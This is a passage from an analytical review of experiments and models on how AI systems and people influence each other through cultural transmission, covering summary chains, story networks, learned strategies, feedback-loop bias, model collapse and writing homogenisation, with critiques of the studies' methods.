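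### Does it matter who goes first?

Acharjee and colleagues asked people and models to summarise news articles, medical abstracts, legal cases and other texts in 50 to 60 words. They say all 700 chains had five steps, but by their own description of the method, the mixed chains had only two. Either a person summarised the original and Llama 3 8B summarised that summary, or the model went first and the person second.

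The researchers introduced three indices for scoring the chains. The first, the information degradation rate, is the average change per step:

degradation rate = average of (1 − similarity between each text and the one before it)

They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. If the similarity is 0.95 at the first step and 0.78 at the second, the rate is (0.05 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.135.

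The second index, meaning preservation entropy, is supposed to measure uncertainty about which facts survive. For each fact in the original, a program estimates the probability p that the fact is still present and calculates −p × log p, then adds up the results for all the facts and averages them over the steps. Lower scores are meant to be better, but the formula gives zero both when a fact has certainly survived and when it has certainly disappeared. A fact with a 5 per cent chance of survival scores 0.15, better than a fact with a 60 per cent chance, which scores 0.31. This may explain why, among the five-step chains, those written by the model Mistral Saba had the worst entropy even though they changed least from step to step.

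For the third measure, the cascaded hallucination propagation index, a language model estimates the probability that the text at each step follows logically from the original. The index is the average of 1 minus this probability over all steps. It detects invented content but not omissions, since a very vague summary can still follow from the original.

| Index (lower is meant to be better) | People only, five steps | Llama 3 only, five steps | Person, then Llama 3 | Llama 3, then person |
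|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation rate | 0.243 | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.245 |
| Preservation entropy | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.077 |
| Hallucination index | 0.543 | 0.266 | 0.198 | 0.181 |

Acharjee and colleagues conclude that the order of people and models in a chain matters, because a model can repair a person's summary while people tend to reinterpret a model's. The evidence for this is very weak. The two orders differ by less than 0.02 on every measure, and the researchers report no significance test. The model also never saw the original, so it could restore a missing detail only by guessing or using general knowledge.

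The results don't clearly favour the order Acharjee and colleagues recommend, either. They also used three standard measures, for a total of six, and the chains that started with the model did better on four. In this comparison, though, the degradation rate is exactly 1 minus the BERTScore, and the hallucination index is exactly 1 minus the standard entailment score, so only four of the measures are distinct. The chains that started with the model did better on three of those.

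The mixed chains had a much lower hallucination index than the human-only chains, but this comparison is unfair because the human-only average covers five steps, including three further steps in which errors could build up. The researchers do not report an average for the first two steps alone, which would have been a better baseline. The five-step chains give a more informative comparison, with an index of 0.54 for people and between 0.18 and 0.34 for the five models. The models' summaries therefore stayed closer to what the original supported. Acharjee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that model-only chains drifted most, which contradicts their own results.

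### Stories in a network

Shiiku and colleagues studied longer transmission in their five-by-five grids, where people and GPT-4o elaborated on their neighbours' stories for 25 rounds. Another 100 people each rated the creativity of 20 stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

To measure diversity, the researchers used TF-IDF, which represents each text by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in the other texts. They compared all the stories a network produced within each block of five rounds. A score near 1 means the stories shared few distinctive words.

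| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity from start to end | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.88 |
| People and GPT-4o | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.86 |

Diversity moved in opposite directions in the AI-only and mixed networks, which the averages do not show. In the AI-only network it started high and fell by 0.034. In the mixed network it started at about the human level, rose by 0.098 and ended higher than in either of the others. Shiiku and colleagues attribute the mixed network's result to people and GPT-4o contributing different material. People kept the original characters and objects, so "John", "cat" and "keys" were still present in the human-only network at the end. GPT-4o dropped them and moved toward dreams and outer space, with words such as "celestial" persisting from round to round.

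The creativity scores fit this account less well. GPT-4o wrote more than half of the stories in the mixed network, and when it worked alone, its stories scored far higher than people's. Yet the mixed network's average score was slightly below that of the human-only network.

A bigger problem is that each condition seems to have had only one network. The AI-only condition used 625 calls to GPT-4o, which exactly fills one grid for 25 rounds, as did the 625 people in the human-only condition. The researchers made 996 calls in total, which leaves 371 for the mixed condition. Those calls and the 254 human participants in that condition also add up to 625. People therefore held about 41 per cent of the places in the mixed network, rather than the half that the researchers report.

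With one network per condition, researchers cannot tell how much two networks of the same kind would differ. A story could cross the whole grid in eight rounds or fewer, so one popular early story could influence most of what followed. If someone in the second round of the mixed network had invented a character that lent itself to many different stories, the later rise in diversity might be due to that character rather than to the mixture of people and AI. The very small p-values for the differences in creativity do not rule this out, because their calculation assumes that the ratings are independent. Even a correlation of 0.05 between stories in the same network would reduce the information in 625 stories to that of about 19 independent ones, and researchers cannot estimate that correlation from a single network.

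*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* describes a larger experiment of the same kind, with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. Diversity again started high in the AI-only networks and then fell sharply, and the mixed networks were the most diverse. This makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance. There is still less evidence about people than the totals suggest. If the grids were the same size as before and each person wrote one story, 1,363 people would fill only two human-only networks, with few left over for the mixed ones.

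The larger experiment also compared people across the conditions, which is closer to measuring AI influence. People in mixed networks wrote much more diverse stories than people who interacted only with other people. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, a 2026 conference abstract by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, adds that people in mixed networks also became more creative. But they had more varied stories to elaborate on. Somebody who receives a story about a singing comet will probably write about a singing comet, without having become more imaginative.

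### Where a person's contribution survives

Li and colleagues instead added people to chains that otherwise consisted of AI, to find out which job a person should do. GPT-4 Turbo did the remaining jobs, and each contributor saw the original writing prompt and the previous contributor's work.

Chains of only people and chains of only AI served as the two reference points. The AI stories averaged 5.10 out of 7 for creativity across the draft and both revisions, and the human stories averaged 4.35. The human stories were more diverse, scoring 0.53 on an embedding-based measure compared with 0.19 for the AI stories. For example, two separate AI chains given the same prompt both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter. In one human chain for that prompt, an AI awakens and experiences consciousness, and in another, scientists fear an AI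 waking up.

The effect of adding people depended strongly on what they did.

| Human role | What followed the last human contribution | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An AI draft and two AI revisions | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | Two AI revisions | 0.28 |
| Reviewing, twice | One AI revision | 0.21 |
| Revising, twice | Nothing | 0.40 |

Human reviewers made almost no difference to diversity, and chains with them were statistically indistinguishable from all-AI chains at every stage. Li and colleagues observed that the AI revisers mostly ignored the reviewers' advice. Human revisers had the largest effect, but they had two advantages. They worked last, so no AI could rewrite their text, and each of their chains had two human revisers, while chains with a human planner or writer had only one person.

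The first drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft itself. Two AI revisions then reduced diversity by 0.04 in the chains with a human plan and by 0.08 in those with a human draft. A likely reason is that a human planner chooses the plot, whereas a human writer starts from an AI's plot and contributes more of the wording. If AI revisers change wording more readily than plot, they will erase more of the writer's contribution. The same AI link can therefore have a stronger attractor for one property of a text than for another.

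Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it increased diversity while preserving the AI's level of creativity. Their evidence that creativity was preserved is the lack of a significant difference, but the experiment had too few chains to detect moderate differences reliably. After correction for multiple tests, the only mixed condition that differed significantly in final creativity from the all-human or all-AI condition was the one with human reviewers, whose stories scored higher than all-human stories. Even the difference between stories with human reviewers, which averaged 5.33, and those with human revisers, which averaged 4.54, was not significant.

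The design measures what one or two people add to a chain of AIs, so it doesn't show how an AI influences a chain of people. Researchers could measure that by placing a single AI in an otherwise human chain, at a different stage each time, and comparing the results with those from the all-human chains.

### What people and models do to a story

Li and colleagues also examined how the stories changed. They divided each story into narrative elements, such as characters or causal links, which they defined as anything whose removal would change a one-sentence summary. The model Grok 4.6 then labelled what each contributor did to each element. The analysis covered the 53 all-human and all-AI chains.

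In human chains, people invented a new element in 51 per cent of operations, compared with 37 per cent in AI chains. People dropped elements in 14 per cent of operations and transformed them, by changing their identity or function, in 8 per cent. AI chains relied much more than human chains did on paraphrasing (44 per cent of their operations) and on elaborating existing elements (10 per cent).

In one human chain, the draft described a young man sleeping on a bench and had little to do with the prompt. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first moments of consciousness, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. In another, a draft implied that a woman named Jackie fell from a cliff, and a later reviser had somebody catch her. AI revisers made much smaller changes. One reworded a phrase about a time traveller being invisible and expanded a brief mention of a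 killing into a scene with a secluded courtyard and masked conspirators.

These percentages depend on the accuracy of Grok's labels. A program checked that the labels followed the coding scheme's rules, but labels that follow the rules can still be wrong. Grok may also have recognised AI writing by its style and been more likely to label it as containing paraphrases for that reason. Still, the pattern matches the embedding results, in which human stories moved further between revisions than AI stories.

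### Why the two experiments disagree about diversity

Shiiku and colleagues found AI stories more diverse than human ones, and Li and colleagues found the reverse. Their results also seem to differ on whether people or models preserve a story. In the first experiment, people kept John and his cat while GPT-4o discarded them, but in the second, people discarded parts of the plot while GPT-4 Turbo reworded them. Youngblood and colleagues generalise from the first experiment when they write that humans preserve what they are given and models discard it. The second experiment suggests that this depends on the task.

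Differences in the starting material probably explain much of the disagreement about diversity. Every story in Shiiku and colleagues' networks descended from the same short text, so anyone who kept its characters made the stories more alike. GPT-4o appeared more diverse partly because it was less faithful to that text than people were. Li and colleagues gave contributors an open prompt instead of a story, so the contributors to each chain had to invent a plot. Copies of one model tended to invent more similar plots than people did.

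The instructions also differed. A model has more freedom to change the subject when it is asked to elaborate and add ideas than when it is asked to revise a finished story in response to a review. This fits Perez and colleagues' finding that models move further from their seeds in more open-ended tasks.

The measures could have produced opposite rankings even for the same stories. "The cat hid the keys" and "A kitten stole his latchkey" have no words in common, so TF-IDF would treat them as completely different, but an embedding model would probably rate them as similar. An AI that retells one plot in varied vocabulary will therefore seem diverse when measured with TF-IDF and repetitive when measured with embeddings. The studies also compared different sets of stories. Li and colleagues compared only stories from separate chains, whereas Shiiku and colleagues compared all the stories in a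 block of rounds, including stories and their own descendants. Including descendants lowers the diversity score of anyone who makes small changes to the stories they receive.

The experiments also differ in their models and settings. Li and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo with the same random seed throughout and a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words). Both choices make the output more repetitive. When they repeated the AI-only chains with a temperature of 1 and a new random seed for each call, diversity rose but stayed below the human level at every stage. The same happened when they gave each AI a different persona. The settings therefore explain only some of the low diversity in their experiment.

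Nobody has yet tested how much each of these differences contributes. Researchers could start by scoring both existing sets of stories with both measures. If the rankings still disagreed, they could then give the same model both tasks. Together, the two experiments suggest that people who ask one model for ideas will tend to receive similar ideas, while people who ask it to embellish a shared story may at first receive quite different ones. Until these tests are done, neither experiment supports a general claim that AI makes culture more or less diverse.

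Mixed groups may also have an advantage in tasks with a correct answer. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied a word-guessing game in which players saw the best earlier guess. They found that groups of people and AI performed best and kept their guesses diverse. Youngblood and colleagues report that models left alone in a collective search settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds, while people explored more widely. Diversity is useful in a word-guessing game because a group that always makes the same kind of guess may never find the word.

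### When the model adapts to the person

An AI does not always pull people toward its own habits. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) studied artificial languages in 15 pairs of two people, 15 pairs of one person and Llama 3 70B, and 15 pairs of two Llamas. The same two partners stayed together throughout, so these were not transmission chains. But the experiment used a language like the one in Kirby and colleagues' iterated learning study, and it shows how two different kinds of learner can influence each other.

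The participants first learned random labels, such as "watopo", for 15 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number of objects. They then played four rounds of a game in which one partner named a picture and the other had to pick it out from three others. Finally, each participant labelled all 27 possible pictures, including the 12 they had not been trained on.

People found the original language hard, and after training they reproduced only 10 per cent of the labels exactly, compared with 45 per cent for Llama. This difference is weak evidence about learning ability, because Llama had the whole list of labels in its prompt. During the game, human pairs replaced most of the labels with ones they invented, and their success rate rose from 52 per cent in the first round to 80 per cent in the last. Mixed pairs succeeded 66 per cent of the time, above the 25 per cent expected from guessing,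 but they finished below the other two kinds of pair.

The languages of the Llama pairs had longer labels and more often used the same label for several pictures. In these pairs, 62 per cent of labels were unique, compared with 84 per cent in human pairs. In both respects, the languages of mixed pairs were more like those of human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner.

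This agrees with the simulations by Navarro and colleagues, in which the learners who gave most weight to their own expectations had the most influence. In this experiment, those learners were the people. The result may not apply to ordinary writing. Llama's only information about the invented language was a list in its prompt, which a program updated as the labels changed, so it had no training on the language that could keep it from adopting a new word. It has had a great deal of training on English stories, news and arguments, and may be far less flexible with those.

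The experiment also ended with the original partners. A new learner might have made a mixed pair's language even more human-like or brought back some of Llama's tendencies, but researchers would have to pass the languages on to test this.

### What the writers believed

These experiments mostly scored texts and labels, and collected very little information about the people who produced them. Li and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed the task and how much they felt they had contributed creatively. Participants' sense of contribution did not differ significantly between roles, even though reviewers had almost no effect on the diversity of the stories. Self-reports may therefore be a poor measure of who influenced whom.

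Kouwenhoven and colleagues told all participants that they were playing with another person. Nine of the 15 people who were actually playing with Llama believed this. Shiiku and colleagues did not tell participants in the mixed network that some stories might come from an AI, according to a revised version of their paper, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025). Neither experiment can show how people respond to text they know comes from an AI, which is often the situation outside the laboratory.

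None of the four main experiments measured whether participants came to believe anything new. Only Acharjee and colleagues used factual texts, and people can summarise such texts without believing them. In the story experiments, each person contributed only once, so the researchers could not see whether someone who had elaborated on one of GPT-4o's cosmic stories would later write differently without an AI's text to start from.

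## Testing whether the influence lasts once the AI is removed

An AI that keeps taking turns in a mixed chain can sustain a difference by itself. If stories in the mixed arm contain fewer caveats at every generation, people may have picked up a more confident way of telling stories, or the AI may be cutting caveats on each of its turns while people have not changed. The scores could look the same in both cases.

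A removal test can show whether an AI's influence depends on its continued presence or whether people pass it on themselves. The AI takes part only in the early generations of a chain, and researchers compare the later, all-human generations with those of a human-only arm. Jacobs and Campbell ran a similar test in 1961 with confederates instead of an AI. The result matters because a company could reverse an influence that fades without the AI by changing its model, but not one that people had begun to pass on themselves.

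An AI's influence should normally fade once the AI is removed. In the two-state example, where people have no reason to prefer either version of a text, the effect halves about every three generations after removal. A removal test therefore needs to run for several generations without the AI. It also needs to measure an outcome that people can reverse, because a detail that the AI drops, such as the chemist's doubt in the playground story, stays lost after removal even if nobody's habits have changed.

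### A gain that soon disappeared

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, asked people to find high-scoring routes through a network of six nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow added or subtracted a fixed number of points, between −100 and +140, and players had 15 seconds to enter eight moves. People tend to reject routes that include a large loss, even when larger gains follow. The researchers wrote an algorithm with the opposite tendency and adjusted it to score about as well as a person.

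The experiment used 1,600 chains of eight players, two for each of 800 networks. In one chain of each pair, the algorithm was the second player. The 177 participants each played up to 80 rounds, never on the same network twice. Before each round, they saw an animation of the previous player's route through that network and its score.

On networks where people's habit of avoiding losses lowered their scores, the person immediately after the algorithm gained an extra 31 points, as much as human-only chains gained in eight generations. The next person gained about 13 extra points, which may have been due to chance, and people further along the chain gained none. The researchers had predicted that the improvement would last.

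Although participants did not know whether a person or an algorithm had produced the route they saw, they copied about 17 per cent fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human routes with the same score. Participants in the human-only chains also copied less from routes with large losses, so the losses probably discouraged copying. In a simulation by the same researchers, performance stayed higher if algorithms kept appearing at random places in the chain, but then the algorithms, rather than the people, would be maintaining the improvement.

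### A strategy that outlived the machines

The team then looked for ways a machine's solution might persist, according to *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development page about this research. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, the final version of their 2025 paper, divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three places in the first generation, and people filled all the other places.

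Players made ten moves through a network of 12 points and could see only the links out of their current position. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and players could reach the 400-point links only by accepting at least three losses. A player who always took the largest immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who took three losses and then seven 400-point links earned 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

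The machines were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They trained on 1,000 of the task's networks in about five minutes, first settling on the short-sighted strategy and then learning the better one. People in the first generation had time to practise on six networks.

Everyone in the four later generations picked a demonstrator by score, watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, tried each network alone and received feedback. They then solved four new networks, and their solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation. No participant encountered the same network twice, so they had to learn a general strategy rather than memorise a route.

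Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy unaided and four others learned it from that person. In each of the 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines, and nine of these populations kept it until the end. The count of nine is lenient, because a population qualified if at least one person in eight averaged more than 2,000 points.

Average scores give a fuller picture. The statistical models in the 2025 version by Brinkmann and colleagues imply the following averages.

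| Generation | Mixed populations | Human-only populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First after the machines | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 |
| Fourth after the machines | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

The final difference was 43 per cent smaller than the first but still above zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 407 points. More than half of the narrowing came from improvement in the human-only populations, and the rest came from a slight decline in the mixed ones. The difference in people's moves also shrank but persisted. In the first generation after the machines, the odds that a move matched what the machines would have done were about three times as high in the mixed populations as in the human-only ones. By the fourth generation, they were about twice as high.

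Four generations are too few to distinguish a permanent change from a slow decline. The number of mixed populations with the strategy fell from 15 to 9 over three rounds of transmission. At that rate, about half of those 9 would lose it within another four generations, and people would be very unlikely to rediscover it.

The participants' written descriptions suggest that many understood the strategy. In mixed populations, only 2.7 per cent of learners described accepting losses on purpose before watching a demonstrator, but 39.8 per cent did afterwards, compared with 1.9 per cent in human-only populations. One advised others to "take a loss for the first three moves" and then go back and forth between two high-scoring points. One participant who never learned the strategy wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all." Later participants did not see these descriptions,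 so they must have worked out the idea from the moves.

### Why one influence lasted and the other faded

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on human culture. People must be unlikely to make the discovery themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and they must be able to see its advantage. If people could easily make the discovery without machines, the human-only populations would soon catch up and the machines would make no lasting difference.

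A visible advantage is most useful when people can choose whom to learn from. Participants in the 2022 experiment saw the previous player's score but had nobody else to watch, so a successful player could not attract more learners. In the later experiment, 86.7 per cent of learners chose the highest scorer available to them.

How players choose whom to watch can greatly affect whether a strategy survives. Suppose only one of eight players knows the best strategy, and 40 per cent of the people who watch that player learn it. Each of the next eight players is offered five of the previous eight to watch, so on average five of them can choose the player who knows the strategy. If they always choose the highest scorer, two people on average will learn the strategy, and it will disappear about 10 per cent of the time. If they choose at random, only one person on average will watch that player,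 and the strategy will disappear about 66 per cent of the time.

The published simulation varied how hard a strategy was to discover and to pass on. It followed 20 generations of 20 simulated people, with five machines added at the start. Each simulated person tried ten times to find a strategy and aimed for the better one only 1 per cent of the time, while the machines tried up to 100,000 times. The machines could introduce strategies that the people would almost never have found, but strategies that were hard to pass on did not survive. Strategies were also less likely to persist when scores were noisy or learners paid them little attention.

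Learnability was also a problem in the real experiment. In the first of ten rounds of pilot studies, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. After the researchers simplified the task, some people discovered the strategy without help, which would have left the machines with nothing to add. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people imitated it without error. Because the researchers had adjusted the task to make persistence possible, the success of nine out of 15 populations does not show how often machine discoveries persist in general.

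Research without machines also suggests that a strategy is more likely to last if it is easy to learn. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Weick and Gilfillan gave groups a strategy for solving a task and then replaced the members. An effective strategy lasted for several generations, while groups quickly abandoned a more complicated one.

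The two machine experiments differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people could learn from | The previous player | One of five players, chosen by score |
| What they saw | One route, shown once | Four solutions, with practice and feedback |
| What they then had to do | Solve the same network | Solve new networks |
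| Machine's skill | Similar to a person's | Much better than most people's |
| How long the effect lasted | One or two people | Four generations in nine of 15 populations |

Researchers could test the role of choice by repeating the 2026 experiment and assigning half of the populations' learners to a random demonstrator.

### Beliefs and values without a score

The machines in the 2026 experiment found a measurably better strategy without any human examples. A language model learns mainly from human writing, and when it retells the news or discusses a moral question, there is usually no score to show that it is right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people would preserve a language model's influence on their beliefs or values.

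Without a score, the AI's influence might fade sooner because people have less reason to prefer its version, or last longer because they have less reason to replace what they have learned. Caldwell and Eve tested this with 20 chains of five people who built spaghetti towers. The first two people in each chain saw photographs of towers that an experimenter had built, with either a square or a triangular base. All participants earned more for taller towers, but half were told that their tower would undergo structural tests (which never took place) before anyone measured it, and that they would earn less if it collapsed.

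In the chains where builders expected tests, the last three builders' towers still resembled the experimenter's more than chance would predict, even though these builders had never seen the experimenter's towers. In the other chains, the resemblance had disappeared. The square design generally produced shorter towers, but people copied it just as faithfully, so people may preserve bad ideas as readily as good ones when they cannot easily tell what works.

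An AI's influence could therefore last longer on beliefs that are hard to check than on a skill with immediate feedback. But the evidence is limited. The main analysis covered only 18 chains, and Caldwell and Eve expected the resemblance to disappear within a few more generations. Their participants also had a good reason to copy, since they believed the towers in the photographs had survived the tests. Jacobs and Campbell's participants had no score either, but their exaggerated estimates still faded, probably because newcomers could see the light for themselves.

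Social pressure could take the place of a score. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, a modelling study, found that copying successful people preserves differences between groups only if those differences affect success. Groups can also maintain arbitrary traditions if members reinforce them as norms. A value that people picked up from an AI might therefore survive if they began to approve of others for holding it, even if it brought no other advantage.

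A belief may be harder to pass on if people accepted it only because they trusted its source. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment in which people accepted an expert's answer to a logical problem and then used poor logical arguments to pass it on. Someone who accepts a chatbot's claim on trust may have the same problem, since friends who hear the claim from them can judge it only by their explanation.

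The difference between the arms may disappear without people returning to their earlier views. If an AI pushes a story in a direction that people already favour, as ChatGPT's content biases often do, the human-only chains may reach the same point later.

A removal test for beliefs could begin with a few texts by a language model, then have people discuss the topic without the AI while newcomers replace them one at a time. Researchers would ask each newcomer a related question that none of the texts had answered. Like the new networks in the 2026 experiment, this would test whether people had learned something they could apply, rather than whether they could repeat the AI's words. It would measure whether a view passes from one person to another, not how long it lasts within one person.

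## Experiments and models in which the AI also learns from people

A frozen model can influence people, but people cannot influence it in return. Outside the laboratory, companies keep training new models on recent text, and many of the people who wrote that text had been using earlier models. The result is a loop:

1. People write articles, posts and messages, sometimes with a chatbot's help.
2. A company collects some of this text, along with people's ratings of chatbot answers, and trains a new model on it.
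3. People read what the new model writes, and some of them change how they write or what they believe.
4. They write again, and the company collects text for the next model.

The attractor of a frozen model is fixed, but it can move when new models are trained on text that earlier models wrote or influenced. Suppose a model drops slightly more caveats from news stories than people do. Its summaries may end up in the next model's training text, along with articles by people who have grown used to confident summaries, and the next model might then drop even more caveats. But readers might tire of overconfident summaries and write more carefully, which would push the next model the other way.

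Researchers can reproduce the first three steps on a small scale by training a simple AI on participants' answers and showing its output to new participants. Repeating the cycle with a chatbot is much harder, because training one takes months and uses text from millions of people. Existing studies therefore simplify part of the cycle, for example by prompting the AI instead of retraining it, or by using simulated people instead of real ones.

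### One turn of the loop

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad.

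Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each set they gave an answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. The main measure was their first answer, which they could not have copied from the network. "More sad" made up 56 per cent of these first answers overall, and 61 per cent in the last 50 trials.

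The network exaggerated the bias because it gave the likeliest answer every time, like the maximisers in iterated learning. If people's answers were unrelated to the faces, a network would do best by always answering "more sad", which would match 53 per cent of them. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53 per cent of them "more sad", after which it gave that answer for every set. When they trained it on almost entirely correct answers with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. A chatbot may exaggerate less, because it usually chooses its words partly at random.

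For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. These people answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, and the next group did not become significantly more biased after seeing their answers. This comparison alone cannot show that people learn more readily from AI, because the network was much more biased than the human partners. So the researchers also ran versions in which they told participants that the network was a person or that the human partners were an AI. The table gives the rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

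| Source of the answers | Participants told it was an AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Both the answers and the label seem to matter, although the label's effect on this measure was clear only in how quickly the bias grew. The label had a larger effect on whether participants changed an answer after a disagreement. They did so 33 per cent of the time when they knew the network was an AI, and 17 per cent when they thought it was a person.

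Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they ran the loop only once. They did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. The original bias came mostly from the first quarter of the trials, and people working alone soon lost it. The network had therefore learned a beginner's error, and people who had already stopped making that error picked it up again from the network.

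An accurate AI can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally large relative to their usual performance.

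A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent showed White men. Participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing these pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. This is direct evidence that a widely used AI can shift a social judgement, at least for a few minutes.

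### People who try not to sound like AI

People may also react against AI. Some writers now avoid words such as "delve" because readers associate them with chatbots. If later models learn from these writers, the writers will need new ways to sound human. Mezeklieva simulated this contest in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam.

In the 21 editing chains, each participant edited a news article to convince an imaginary professor that a person, not GPT-5.2, had written it. After each turn, Mezeklieva gave GPT-5.2 the participant's edits and explanations and told it to apply the same strategies to two other articles. The next participant saw those articles as examples of how the AI now wrote. GPT-5.2 followed these prompts and was not retrained.

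A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had said that their edits failed to make the text more human. No chain ended early, although three of the 21 people in the last generation said their edits had failed. Only the people who edited the texts judged them, so the texts may not have become any more convincing.

The clearest change was in lexical diversity, which fell steadily by about 10 points per generation from starting values between about 115 and 290. The combined vocabulary of all the texts in a generation also became less varied. Many participants said they had chosen simpler words or shortened sentences. One left in a spelling mistake "because AI's don't make simple typos like this". People who each try to sound unlike AI may therefore write more like one another.

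The experiment cannot show how much of this was a response to the AI, because it had no comparison chains in which the AI's style stayed the same, or in which people edited the article without trying to sound human. Texts often become simpler in human chains anyway, as Bartlett's did. Vocabulary also lost variety fastest in the chains where it was most varied, as one would expect if people were moving all the articles toward a plainer style. Participants may also have ignored the examples and relied on what they already believed about ChatGPT.

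### Ten generations of retraining

When models train repeatedly on text from other models, they can lose variety and quality, a process called model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) treats this process as iterated learning. The researchers trained two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on 50,000 passages from a public text collection. Each trained model then wrote 50,000 new passages, which became the training text for the next generation. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, starting from the original model each time, so every learner in the chain had the same prior.

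Rare forms disappeared first. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of the grammatical constructions had kept 32 per cent of their original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 per cent. The models were writing "wringed" instead of "wrung" by the third generation, but still used the much more common "went" at the end.

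The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With LLaMA-2, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. Chains that began with artificially regular text scored 0.52 at first but ended at 0.33, so the starting text had little effect on the final score.

Selection prevented most of this decline. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of passages that another model rated best at communicating their content, the final score was 0.48, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70 per cent. The result resembles the second experiment by Kirby and colleagues, in which removing ambiguous words from the training material prevented languages from shrinking to a few words. People who publish only the AI text they find useful might have a similar effect on future models, but the experiment by Guo and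 colleagues involved no people.

The experiment is also an extreme case, since each generation of models trained only on text from the previous one. Guo and colleagues cite research in which models did not collapse when their training data still included earlier human text. Companies can also keep old text, and people continue to write new text. The effect on human culture depends on whether people keep using the rare forms that models lose.

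### When a shared model makes writers more alike

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, address this mathematically. In their main model, each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and both the writers and the AI adjust at every step:

writer's target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × AI's style

writer's new style = (1 − α) × current style + α × target

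AI's new style = β × current style + (1 − β) × average style of all writers

Here λ is how much the writer conforms to the AI, α is how quickly the writer changes, and β is how much of its old style the AI keeps after retraining. With a frozen AI, β is 1.

Suppose one writer prefers to hedge 60 per cent of claims and another 20 per cent, while the AI hedges 10 per cent. Both writers give the AI's style a weight of one half. The equations lead to these results:

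| AI | First writer | Second writer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Frozen | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Shared and retrained | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Personal and retrained | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

In the last row, each writer has a personal AI that takes two thirds of its new training from that writer and one third from the average of both writers.

The frozen AI only halves the difference between the writers, because both keep returning to their preferred styles. Retraining moves the AI to the writers' own average of 40 per cent, so its original preference for fewer hedges no longer has any effect. The difference between the writers does not shrink any further. In this model, writers become identical if they give their own preferences no weight.

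The results change when some writers conform more than others. If the first writer gives the AI a weight of 80 per cent and the second 20 per cent, the retrained AI settles at 28 per cent, much closer to the less conforming writer. The simulations by Navarro and colleagues gave extra influence to confident learners for a similar reason. With the retrained AI, the two writers differ by 13 points, compared with 2 with the frozen AI. But when Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, the retrained AI left them less diverse than the frozen one did.

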